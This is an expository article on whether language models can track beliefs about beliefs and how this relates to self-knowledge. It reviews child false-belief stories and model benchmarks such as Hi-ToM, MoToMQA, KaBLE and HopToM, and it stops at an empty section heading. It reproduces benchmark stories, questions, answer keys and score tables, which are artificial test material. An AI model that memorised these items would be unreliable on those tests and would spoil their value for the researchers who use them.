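# Second-order theory of mind in language models and its relation to self-knowledge

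## Beliefs about beliefs, and what it means for a model to know itself

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to agents and use them to predict what those agents do. People use it to keep a secret, or to guess why a friend is waiting at the wrong station. Developmental psychologists have tested it in children for more than forty years, mostly with short stories in which one character misses something. Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models. Second-order theory of mind is the ability to track what one party believes about another's beliefs. This includes what someone believes about oneself, so the ability looks related to self-knowledge. Psychologists dispute how closely the two are related in people, and for machines the question is largely open.

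A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that developers first train the model on vast amounts of text to predict the next token from the ones before it. They then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters mark as good. A model that has to answer immediately must choose its answer in a single pass through its network. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, all of which becomes input for the next token. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) separates the two conditions because a model that writes first can copy out the facts of a scenario and step through them, while one that succeeds in a single pass may have learned to build and use a representation of other minds inside its own weights,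 the numbers that training adjusts.

### The chocolate and the ice-cream van

*Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) gives a typical first-order story. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. While he is away, his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. A child who hears the story is then asked where Murat will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the drawer. To reach it, the child has to attribute to Murat a first-order belief (a belief about the world) that the child knows is false. Most three-year-olds say the toy box. They are reporting where the chocolate really is rather than guessing, since guesses would split between the two places.

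Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer tested beliefs about beliefs in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream. Mary has no money and goes home to fetch some, expecting the van to stay. The man then tells John that he is moving the van to the church, and John goes home. On the way to the church, the man passes Mary's house and tells her about the move too, but John doesn't know this. Later, John goes to Mary's house, and her mother says that she has gone to buy an ice cream. The test question is where John thinks Mary has gone. Psychologists still use the story. *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning* gave it to ten- to twelve-year-olds in Athens, and *Pretense and Executive Function* (2026) turned it into a video, with a shop entrance in place of the church.

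The van is at the church, and Mary and John both know this. But John's belief about Mary's belief, a second-order belief, is out of date, so he thinks she has gone to the park. A child asked where John thinks Mary has gone will say the church if they go by the van's location or by Mary's own belief. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* concludes that only a child who represents John's second-order belief can answer correctly. That conclusion is a little strong, because a child who always names the first place in the story would also say the park. Still, different events determine the two layers of the question, which gives it what You, Wang and colleagues (2026) call an effective order of two in *Beyond Belief Nesting*.

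Children begin to pass first-order questions at about four and, according to Arslan and colleagues, need another one to three years to pass second-order ones. Miller (2009), in the review *Children's understanding of second-order mental states*, puts the first successes at five or six. The ice-cream van story is one of the harder tests. *Desires and beliefs* (2025) gives seven as the usual age for passing it, and the children in that study, all under seven, scored below chance. The older children were no longer below chance on another second-order story, about a chocolate bar, so the age of success depends on the story as well as on the number of beliefs in it.

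Scoring below chance requires a consistent mistake, and Arslan and colleagues tried to identify it. In their extended version of the chocolate story, Murat watches through the window as Ayla moves the chocolate to the toy box, and Ayla does not notice him. While both children are gone, their mother moves it again, to the TV stand. The question "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?" now has a different answer for each level of reasoning: the TV stand is where the chocolate is, the toy box is where Murat thinks it is, and the drawer is where Ayla thinks he thinks it is. Of 72 children aged five and six, 17% answered correctly. Among the wrong answers, 65% were the toy box and 29% the TV stand, so most of the children who failed had considered what Murat believed but not what Ayla thought he believed. In a preliminary result that Arslan and colleagues cite, however,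 about 60% of children that age named the real location.

### "She thinks I don't know"

In both stories the child reasons about two other people. The birthday-puppy story, which Kloo, Sodian and colleagues (2021) used in *Knowing minds*, shows what changes when the thinker is one of the people in the story. Peter's mother has hidden a puppy in the basement for his birthday and, to keep the surprise, tells him that he will get a toy. Peter finds the puppy by accident. His grandmother then rings and asks his mother what Peter thinks he is getting. To predict the mother's reply ("some toy"), a child hearing the story needs a second-order belief about other people, namely that the mother thinks Peter expects a toy. Peter could work out the same thing, but his belief would be partly about himself, because he would be thinking that his mother thinks he doesn't know about the puppy.

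Peter and the listening child must both keep track of what Peter has seen and what his mother knows about it. Peter must also recognise that his mother's belief is about him, and that it is wrong. So he needs some representation of himself as a thing in the world that other people can have true or false beliefs about. This representation can be minimal, little more than a record of what he has seen with the label "me" attached.

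Peter can be right about what his mother believes without accurately predicting his own behaviour. He may feel sure that he will act surprised at the party and then burst out laughing. Similarly, someone who knows that she will order the same dish as always can predict her own behaviour correctly without considering anyone's beliefs about her. Strategic situations can require both abilities. If Peter wants to know what his mother will do once she sees his face, he first has to predict his own expression.

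A user might believe that a language model has not read an attached file when the file is in its input. To recognize this false belief, the model must connect the "you" of the conversation with the system producing the answer, and it must separate what is in its input from what the user thinks is there. Neither step requires it to predict its next output. A good score on questions about users' beliefs about the model therefore does not show that the model can predict itself, and experiments are needed to test whether the two abilities occur together.

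### Four things that go by the name of self-knowledge

"Self-knowledge" covers at least four abilities, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

One kind of self-knowledge is knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. In Ackerman's experiments, for example, a model plays a character who has left a room and should realise that things there may have changed since. Researchers can check this kind of self-knowledge against the information the model had.

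Self-prediction means forecasting one's own behaviour. Researchers might, for example, ask a model to predict which of two options it would pick, then compare the prediction with its choice in a separate run. A correct prediction does not by itself show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

Reporting internal states is different again, and harder to test. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020) show why in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*. Their participants judged which of two patches was lighter, or which was denser, and then either stated how confident they were or placed a bet on being right. People could bet sensibly on this task without insight into their own uncertainty. Easy judgements feel pleasant because they are processed smoothly, and people in a good mood take more risks, so the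 ease of a judgement could influence the bet without the participant noticing that it was easy. Likewise, an internal state can influence a model's output without the model being able to report it, so testing a report requires an independent measurement of the state.

Self-attribution of mind is a model's statement that it is or is not conscious, sentient or a person, whether or not the statement is accurate. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, measured it with five questions, on consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and soul. They removed from three fairly small models the internal signal that leads each to refuse harmful requests. The models' ratings of their own minds rose on all five questions, by between 1.2 points (personhood) and 2.9 points (agency). Scores on three tests of theory of mind did not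 change significantly, though accuracy on one of them, a test of nested beliefs called Hi-ToM, fell by about four percentage points (p = 0.063), so removing the signal could have slightly impaired that ability. Since the large rise in self-attribution came with no rise in theory of mind, what a model says about having an inner life is poor evidence of how well it reasons about other minds.

Experiments that study self-knowledge alongside theory of mind in language models mostly measure how well a model predicts its own behavior and recognizes what it does not know. Researchers can check both independently against a correct answer, but they have no agreed correct answer for whether a model is right to attribute a mind to itself.

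### Three hypotheses

Carruthers (2009) defends the closest link between knowing others and knowing oneself in *How we know our own minds*. He argues that people have no direct access to their own beliefs and intentions, and that they interpret themselves, quickly and unconsciously, with the same ability they use to interpret others. As evidence, he cites the many cases in which people sincerely misreport their own attitudes. If something similar is true of language models, they use the same mechanism to interpret themselves and others.

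A second hypothesis is duller and quite possibly correct. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most tasks, so scores on nested beliefs and scores on self-prediction could rise together without anything specific connecting them. Both would merely follow general capability. The remaining hypothesis is that the abilities are separate. For people, this is the view that distinct brain networks handle one's own mental states and other people's. The three make different predictions:

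| Hypothesis | Across all models | Among models of equal general capability | If researchers disrupt one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Scores rise together | Scores still rise together | The other suffers too |
| General capability | Scores rise together | The link disappears | The other suffers only if performance drops generally |
| Separate abilities | Scores may or may not rise together | No link, and some models do well on one and badly on the other | The other survives |

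A raw correlation across models is therefore weak evidence about whether the same mechanism underlies self-knowledge and theory of mind. Comparing models at equal capability gives stronger evidence, but a single mechanism could still perform differently on the two tasks. Nicholson and colleagues point out that one system may receive different inputs in the two cases. A person can draw on inner speech and bodily feelings when interpreting herself, but not when interpreting a neighbour. A model might use one mechanism for both tasks and still fail to interpret itself because that mechanism receives little information about the model's own states.

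Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish giving the same answers as people from computing them in the same way. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, a standard check of whether an animal recognises its own reflection, without recognising itself. The single-mechanism hypothesis is about computation, but tests record only answers, so two high scores cannot confirm it without some evidence of how the model produced them.

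In people, the evidence leans towards mindreading and metacognition sharing resources. Nicholson and colleagues compared 25 autistic children and adolescents, a group that tends to find mindreading difficult, with 25 others of matching age and IQ. The autistic participants rated their confidence less accurately, but their bets were no less accurate. In a second experiment, adults without autism became worse at rating their confidence when they did a mindreading task at the same time, but their betting did not get worse. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) adds that an equally demanding task without mindreading did not have this effect, though it also notes a study of autism with contrary results.

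The evidence from children is more mixed. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) hid a toy in a box and asked 92 children between about three and seven whether they knew which toy it was. When the children had seen no toys beforehand, even the youngest admitted ignorance 97% of the time. When they had seen two toys but not which one went in, correct answers fell to 22% among the youngest and 35% among the five-year-olds, then jumped to 93% at six. Most of the younger children insisted that they knew, even when the experimenter asked whether they were just guessing. Showing them ten toys instead of two made no difference, so Rohwer and colleagues conclude that children mistake the ease of thinking of an answer for knowledge. Yet earlier studies found that four- and five-year-olds mostly judge correctly that a puppet in the same position does not know. This is hard to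 reconcile with any theory that children understand others by projecting from themselves. Rohwer and colleagues suggest that children judge the puppet by whether it saw the toy go in, and themselves by whether an answer comes to mind. Kloo and colleagues then followed 67 children over time. Second-order scores at five predicted how well a child recognised its own ignorance nine months later (r = 0.35, or 0.29 after controls for verbal ability and inhibition), but second-order scores measured at the later age barely correlated with it (r = 0.09). Ackerman notes the similarity to language models, which were worse at recognising their own ignorance than a teammate's when they had to answer at once. The outcomes are similar, but no one has shown that models fail because they treat a guess as knowledge, as four-year-olds seem to.

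## Scores on story questions about nested beliefs

Researchers usually test language models on nested beliefs with stories like the one about the ice-cream van, and count the right answers. Scores have risen a good deal since 2023, but they depend heavily on which questions researchers pick and how they ask them.

### A carrot in a red basket

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, wrote a program that produces stories of this kind. Each has five characters, who enter and leave rooms and move objects between containers over one to three chapters. In a one-chapter example, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah enter a hall where there is a carrot in a red basket. William, Jack and Charlotte leave in that order without touching it. Noah moves the carrot to a green envelope and leaves. Hannah, now alone, moves it back to the red basket and leaves. All five meet in a waiting room, where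 Charlotte tells everyone that the carrot is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells Charlotte that it is in a blue container. The program also adds irrelevant lines, such as one saying that Noah sees a monkey and another saying that Charlotte dislikes the tomato.

About half the stories contain misleading claims like Charlotte's and Hannah's, and every story comes with rules for handling them. Characters tend to lie, and telling a lie does not change what the liar believes. A listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, because that speaker may have seen more. All the characters know the order in which the others left, and all of them hear a public claim. Under these rules, the carrot story gives the following questions and answers:

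| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the carrot really? | Red basket |
| 1 | Where does William think the carrot is? | Green envelope |
| 2 | Where does Hannah think William thinks the carrot is? | Green envelope |
| 3 | Where does Jack think Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is? | Green envelope |
| 4 | Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is? | Green envelope |

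William last saw the carrot in the red basket, but Charlotte left after him, so he believes her announcement. Hannah knows the announcement is false because she put the carrot back herself. She also heard the announcement and knows that William will have believed it. Jack and Charlotte can work this out too, so adding layers of belief doesn't change the answer. A model that only works out what William thinks will therefore get all four belief questions right. This is common in Hi-ToM, where You and colleagues found that only 2.5% of fourth-order questions need a separate event for each layer.

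The zeroth-order question is the factual control. If a model gets it wrong, it has probably lost track of the story, so its mistakes about William and Hannah are poor evidence about how it handles beliefs. But the control in Hi-ToM is much shorter and simpler than the fourth-order question, so a model can pass it and still misread the grammar of "Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks".

In the test by He and colleagues, the model picks its answer from a list of 15 containers. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) puts the score for guessing at about 6.7%. The right answers are also spread fairly evenly over the length of the stories, whereas in two older sets of machine-written stories, the answer was always one of the last two containers or there were only two to choose from. He and colleagues report both standard accuracy, the share of questions that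 the model answers correctly, and joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. Under joint accuracy, a lucky guess on a fourth-order question doesn't count if the model got a lower-order one wrong.

### Hi-ToM scores since 2023

The first scores, now out of date, come from June 2023, when GPT-4 was the best of the four models that He and colleagues tested. It scored 58.1% when it only picked an option and 59.9% when prompted to think step by step, while GPT-3.5 scored 27.5% and 35.5%. Joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the factual question to nearly zero at fourth order. Misleading claims in the stories also lowered scores. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 scored 64.0% on stories without such claims and 55.7% on stories with them.

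He et al. concluded that reasoning step by step hardly helps. But their sample prompt asks for step-by-step thinking and then tells the model to "Provide the answer first, and then explain it." A model that follows this instruction writes its answer before its reasoning, so the written reasoning can't improve the answer. The small gain they found is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning written before the answer.

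Their analysis of GPT-4's mistakes is more useful. GPT-4 repeated its first-order answer on 72.4% of second-order questions, although the two correct answers are the same in only 30.9% of cases. It often answered a question about Hannah's view of William as if it were only about William. Most of the five- and six-year-olds who failed the extended chocolate story made the same kind of mistake.

You et al. tested much newer models on Hi-ToM in September 2026. With written reasoning, GPT-6 Sol averaged 80.3% across all five orders, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 70.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5%. These averages include the factual questions, which tend to be easy, so they slightly overstate how well the models handle nested beliefs.

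Some of the Hi-ToM answer key is wrong. Every question appears twice in the published data, once in each prompt format, and You and colleagues found that for 138 of the 600 questions the two copies have different "correct" answers. The conflicts affect 35 of the 120 questions at second order, 48 at third and 55 at fourth. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of such a question gets at least one wrong, so a consistent model cannot score above 88.5% on the full set of 1,200 prompts. The highest score You and colleagues obtained was 87.6%, from a system in which a model transcribes the story into records and an ordinary program looks up the answer.

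Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, give scores order by order, for a selection of 400 Hi-ToM questions with 80 at each order. These are the results with a standard step-by-step prompt:

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% | 90.5% |
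| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% | 76.0% |

All four models answered every factual control question correctly, so their mistakes on the belief questions are not simply failures to follow the story. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 dropped most between first and second order and changed little after that. GPT-5.4 scored higher at fourth order than at second, but this may well be chance, because with 80 questions per cell the margin of error on a score of 60% is about ten points either way. Still, if every layer added a new piece of reasoning, one would expect scores to keep falling.

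Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.3% on Hi-ToM in Lei and colleagues' tests but 70.6% in those by You and colleagues. Lei and colleagues left Gemini's built-in reasoning at its default setting, which is high, while You and colleagues did not request extended thinking in their main runs. That could explain part of the gap, but results with RecToM, a method devised by Lei and colleagues, suggest that it does not explain all of it. In RecToM, the model first constructs everything the outer character saw, then works out from that account what the inner character saw. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5% with this method, and turning its reasoning effort down to low reduced the score by only about one point. You and colleagues tried RecToM on the same model and got 67.5%. The difference probably comes from the choice of questions, the faulty answer key or the way each team adapted the prompts. Hi-ToM scores from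 different papers are therefore not comparable, and the rise from GPT-4's 59.9% to GPT-6 Sol's 80.3% is only a rough guide to progress.

Lei and colleagues also used FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave, so some characters miss part of what is said. Second-order questions were not consistently harder than first-order ones in this test. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 all did better on the second-order questions, with Gemini 3 Flash answering 90.2% of them correctly against 77.4% of the first-order ones. Only GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on them (86.7% against 89.0%). A typical mistake, even with RecToM, was to assume that a character who arrived for the end of a conversation had heard all of it. Confusion about who heard what can lead to wrong answers on first-order questions as easily as on second-order ones.

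### People and models on the same statements

Hi-ToM has no human scores. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) collected human scores for their own test, MoToMQA, in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories by hand, each about 200 words long with three to five characters, on subjects such as competition at work, infidelity and a death. Respondents judge whether each of 20 statements about a story is true or false. Ten statements are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each order from two to six. The other ten are about facts in the story.

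Street et al. count the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. Their order two corresponds to an ordinary first-order belief question, and their order three to a second-order question like the one in the ice-cream van story. At the highest orders, they also count mental-state verbs that are side by side rather than nested. You et al. found only three or four nested mental states in the statements at orders five and six.

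In April 2023, 29,259 adults in the United Kingdom, all with English as a first language, each read one story twice and judged one statement. Street and colleagues tested the models by comparing the probability that each gave to "true" with the probability it gave to "false". The models therefore had to answer at once, with no written reasoning. The two best did about as well as people:

| Order, counting the respondent | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | People |
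|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 71% | 93% | 82% |
| All mental-state statements | 84% | 89% | 90% |
| Factual statements | 94% | 94% | 98% |

The other three models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. PaLM got 59% of the mental-state statements right and GPT-3.5 got 52.5%. LaMDA answered "true" to every statement.

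Street and colleagues' abstract overstates GPT-4's performance at order six by presenting it as better than adults'. They tested each order with only 14 statements, each presented in four slightly different ways, so a statement that a model always gets wrong lowers its score at that order by seven points. GPT-4's lead at order six amounts to about one and a half statements and is not statistically significant by their own test. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at any single order was at order five, where adults did better.

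The human scores also measure the accuracy of the majority's answers rather than that of a typical person. Street and colleagues wanted one answer per statement, as they had for the models, so they used the majority's answer. If 60% of readers judged a statement correctly, the human answer counted as correct. A majority is often right even when many individuals are wrong, so the average participant may have scored well below 90%, and GPT-4 would probably have done better in a comparison with individuals. That would be a different claim from matching the majority, though, and the published figures are not enough to establish it.

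The factual statements are a better control than Hi-ToM's single question. They contain between two and six pieces of information, to match the orders of the mental-state statements, so a respondent who struggles only with long sentences should do badly on both kinds. GPT-4 scored 94.3% on facts and 88.6% on mental states, and people scored 97.5% and 90.4%. Both gaps are statistically significant, so length alone does not explain the errors. GPT-3.5 and PaLM scored only 63% and 60% on the facts, although Street and colleagues write that they did well. Scores that close to guessing mean that the two models had trouble with the stories or with the true-or-false format, so their low scores on mental states are not evidence of any special difficulty with minds. Both also changed their answers depending on whether the question was worded "true or false" or "false or true", which GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM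 did not.

All five models are now old. Street and colleagues queried them between February 2023 and January 2024, and the journal article of January 2026 reports the same scores as the 2024 preprint. The article differs mostly in its wording. The preprint says GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM have higher-order theory of mind at or slightly below the level of adults, while the article says they perform at that level on these tasks. The team left the stories out of the preprint so that they would not end up in training data. The article includes them, so a high score from a newer model will be harder to interpret.

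### When "I" is the user

These stories are about fictional characters, but a test called KaBLE includes questions about the user's beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 13,000 short questions without stories, in 13 tasks, about the difference between facts, beliefs and knowledge. In one task, the prompt consists of "I believe that", a claim that may be false, and a question about whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, regardless of whether the claim is true or the model believes it, because the user has just said so.

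Models in the 2024 preprint answered questions about false beliefs correctly 54.4% of the time when the belief was the user's and 80.7% of the time when it was a third person's. The later journal version covers 24 models, and Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports its figures for the newer ones as 62.6% and 95%. Lack of factual knowledge is an unlikely reason for the remaining errors about users' beliefs, since the newest models were more than 90% reliable at telling true claims from false ones, according to a summary of the journal article by Science Media Centre Spain.

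The two versions of the question require the same logic, so a model that gets 95% on one presumably has the ability to answer the other. A likely explanation for the low score is that developers train chatbots to correct users who say something false, and the chatbots do this even when the user asks about a belief rather than the fact. If so, the low score reflects this training more than the model's ability to infer beliefs. Either way, a user who asks about their own belief gets a correction.

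Most of KaBLE involves a single belief, but its recursive-knowledge tasks use sentences in which one person knows that a second person knows something. Suzgun and colleagues report in the journal version that recent models handle these tasks competently, though with inconsistent reasoning. The tasks are easier than they look because nobody can know something false. If James knows that Mary knows the shop is shut, then the shop is shut and they both know it. The ice-cream van story is hard because John's belief about Mary is out of date, which can't happen in a chain of "knows".

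A high score on any of these tests shows that a model can correctly answer questions about people in texts of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about how the model finds the answers. RecToM reached 100% on the Hi-ToM selection with GPT-5.4 by making the model keep explicit lists of who was in the room at each point, while ordinary code updated some of them. A model without such help might do something similar internally, or it might just name the container from the last public announcement, which would have given the right answer about the carrot. One way to tell the difference is to test models on slightly altered versions of familiar stories, and models have often failed such tests.

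The tests also don't require the model to place itself among the characters. Street and colleagues list the third-person format of their stories as a limitation of their study, and Hi-ToM uses the same format. KaBLE includes the user's beliefs, but these are about the world, never about the model. A model could answer every question about Hannah and William without representing itself, just as a child can follow the story of the birthday puppy without being Peter. To put a model in Peter's position, researchers have to give someone in the conversation a belief about the model, preferably a false one, and test whether the model detects it.

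## Questions that look second-order but can be answered with less

The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" mentions two people's beliefs, but whether a model has to work out both depends on the story. If Amy and Ben have watched everything together, the right answer is where the cake is. Researchers usually classify such questions by counting the beliefs in the wording. You et al. count events in the story instead, and by their count most second-order questions in three existing tests need only one.

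### Counting events instead of words

Suppose Amy and Ben see someone put a cake in a box. Later, Amy moves the cake to a crate without noticing that Ben is watching through a window. You et al. write a perspective record for each event. It contains the cake's location, the people whose own belief about the location changes, and what each of them knows about who else was watching. The record for the box puts Amy and Ben in one group, because each knows that the other was there. The record for the crate has an arrow from Ben to Amy, because Ben knows that Amy knows about the move, but Amy doesn't know that Ben does.

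Next, they split the question into belief prefixes, the chains of belief that start with the first person named. Here these are "Amy thinks" and "Amy thinks Ben thinks". For each prefix, they search backwards through the records for the latest event that supports it. An event supports "Amy thinks" if it changed Amy's own belief. It supports "Amy thinks Ben thinks" if Amy knows about it and believes that Ben does too.

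For a question with k beliefs, let s₁ be the latest event that supports the first prefix, s₂ the latest that supports the second, and so on up to sₖ. The effective order is the number of different events in this list:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

It can't be higher than k. A question where r equals k has full effective order. The same question about the cake can have an effective order of two or one:

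| | Ben watches unseen | Amy and Ben watch openly |
|---|---|---|
| Latest event for "Amy thinks" | Move to the crate | Move to the crate |
| Latest event for "Amy thinks Ben thinks" | Cake goes in the box | Move to the crate |
| Effective order (r) | 2 | 1 |
| Right answer | Box | Crate |
| Where the cake is | Crate | Crate |
| Where Amy thinks it is | Crate | Crate |
| Where Ben thinks it is | Crate | Crate |

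A model that reports the cake's location, Amy's belief or Ben's belief gets the question wrong when Ben watches unseen, but right when they both watch openly. The order of the names also matters. "Where does Ben think Amy thinks it is?" has an effective order of one even when Ben watches unseen, because he saw Amy put the cake in the crate.

An effective order of two doesn't rule out every shortcut, though. Suppose Ben and Amy see the cake in the box, Ben goes home, and Amy moves the cake to the crate and then back. Amy's belief depends on her last move, and her belief about Ben's belief depends on what they saw together, so r is two. But the right answer is the box whether the question is about Amy's belief, her belief about Ben's belief, or the cake's real location. You et al. therefore check separately whether the right answer matches the answer to a simpler question.

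A model can also ignore Amy and answer where Ben thinks the cake is. "Ben thinks" is not a prefix of the question, so r doesn't detect this shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer whenever Amy is right about Ben's belief, for example if he leaves before she moves the cake and she knows that he left. To block it, the story has to make Amy wrong about what Ben believes, as John is about Mary's belief in the ice-cream van story.

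Effective order also leaves out how much else happens in the story. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) gives an earlier measure, based on the number of states someone has to track to answer correctly, such as an object's position or a belief about it. Changes unrelated to the question also add to the score. Two questions with the same effective order can therefore differ a lot in difficulty if one has a much longer or busier story.

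### Most second-order questions need one event

You and colleagues applied their method to Hi-ToM and to two other sets of machine-written stories, ToMi and ExploreToM. They took the events from the logs of the programs that wrote the stories, so mistakes in the answer keys don't affect the results:

| Test | Order of question | Questions | Mean r | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
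| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 2 | 120 | 1.40 | 40.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 3 | 120 | 1.68 | 9.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

ToMi and ExploreToM stop at second order, so Hi-ToM's 40.0% is the figure to compare with theirs.

Layers collapse in three ways. In Hi-ToM, 54% of the collapsed layers are subsumed perspectives, where the extra person shares the event that settles another layer, as when Amy and Ben watch the move together. Another 33% are idle gaps, where someone leaves but nothing happens to the object while they are away. The remaining 13% are reported mental states, where a single sentence settles several layers at once, for example by telling the reader what Amy thinks Ben believes. In ExploreToM, idle gaps are the most common cause, accounting for 2,881 of the 3,080 second-order questions that fall short of full effective order.

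In Hi-ToM, the right answer to 80 of the 120 second-order questions (66.7%) is also the object's real location or the belief of the first person named, so these questions have a simpler route to the right answer. For 72 of these, the overlap is unavoidable because a single event settles both layers. The other eight need two events that happen to give the same location. Some of the remaining 40 questions may still be answerable by ignoring the first person. At fourth order, 85.0% of the answers match the real location or the answer to a shorter prefix.

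A model that always gave the first person's own belief would get at least 60% of Hi-ToM's second-order questions right, assuming the answer key is correct. In the tests by Lei and colleagues described in the previous section, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 did little or no better than that. They may not have used this shortcut, but their scores are not evidence of second-order reasoning. The shortcut alone can't explain the much higher scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5.

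MoToMQA, the test on which GPT-4 roughly matched adults, requires even less second-order reasoning. Its stories are hand-written and have no event logs, so You and colleagues had a language model identify the events, which makes this part of the audit less reliable. Fourteen statements have the form of a second-order belief question, but their mean effective order is 1.07, so only one of them needs two events. The story spells out the nested mental state for 10 of the 21 true statements with three or more nested mental states. Human and model scores on this test are therefore weak evidence about second-order reasoning.

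### Partial chains in tests for people

Psychologists had already found this problem in tests of people. Earlier studies had reported that most adults can follow four or five nested mental states, and some people as many as eight. But Wilson, Hruby and colleagues found in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (2023) that people can answer many of the questions correctly by following only part of the chain. For example, one true-or-false statement from an earlier study, which is false, has nine nested mental states and begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think that Frank believed". Wilson and colleagues shortened the chain in 16 different ways, starting from either end, and 14 of the shorter statements were also false.

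They then wrote new stories in which the characters know different things, so that most partial chains lead to a wrong answer. In one, a child's drawing moves from a box to a bush, under a car and into the house, and each family member misses a different part of its journey. With five nested beliefs and seven possible answers, people got 80% right on the old stories and 17% on the new ones, where guessing would give 14%. The new stories have five characters instead of four, and one is much longer than the old ones. This extra complexity may explain some of the drop, but it's hard to believe it explains all of it.

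### A test that requires every layer

HopToM, by You and colleagues, is an attempt at a test without these problems. They decided who would know what before writing any stories. They then wrote 10 variants of each of 10 basic plots, changing the names, places and objects, and produced every variant as both prose and dialogue. Each of the 200 texts has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, all with full effective order. Each also has four similarly worded controls, in which layers collapse or a simpler answer is also correct. Models have to write an answer rather than choose from a list.

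The scores for direct answers to the 1,000 certified questions, without extended thinking, are much lower than on Hi-ToM. The last row gives the average when You and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, on the prose versions only:

| Model | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
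| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Average, direct | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Average, step by step | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

The average score for direct answers drops by almost 30 points between first and second order, then barely changes at third order. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash do better at third order than at second. Scores don't keep falling at fifth order either, perhaps because a model that names an early location will sometimes be right by luck. The events that settle a certified question run backwards in time, so the answer to the deepest question usually comes from near the start of the story.

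Models can still answer certified questions correctly by a simpler route. You et al. tested two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on certified questions of second order and above. When the answer matched that for a shorter prefix of the chain, the real location, or the first or last person's own belief, Gemma got 64% and Qwen 56%. When there was no such match, both got 10%. So a model's score on certified questions can still overstate how well it handles the whole chain.

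Written reasoning helps a lot, but it helps some models much more than others. On the certified questions in prose, it raised Claude Opus 5.5 from 35.2% to 59.6% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 60.0%, but GPT-6 Sol only from 55.4% to 58.0%. With extended thinking on, the four models averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. A fourth-order score of 20% therefore shows how models do when they answer straight away, and is much weaker evidence of what they can do when they work through the problem.

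The answer format also matters. You and colleagues gave the models the same prose questions with seven options, including "I don't know". On certified questions and controls combined, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. Gemini 3 Flash rose by about ten points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by six. You and colleagues point out that options can give clues and let a model rule out wrong answers. But the wrong options can include the object's real location and the answers to shorter chains, and ruling those out takes much of the reasoning being tested. Claude also scored only 32.5% on the controls when it had to write its own answer, which suggests that something other than full effective order was holding it back. The results don't show whether the open questions understate Claude's ability or the options give too much away. Either way, its 33.0% on second-order questions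 is weak evidence that it can't do second-order reasoning.

### Where the wrong answers come from

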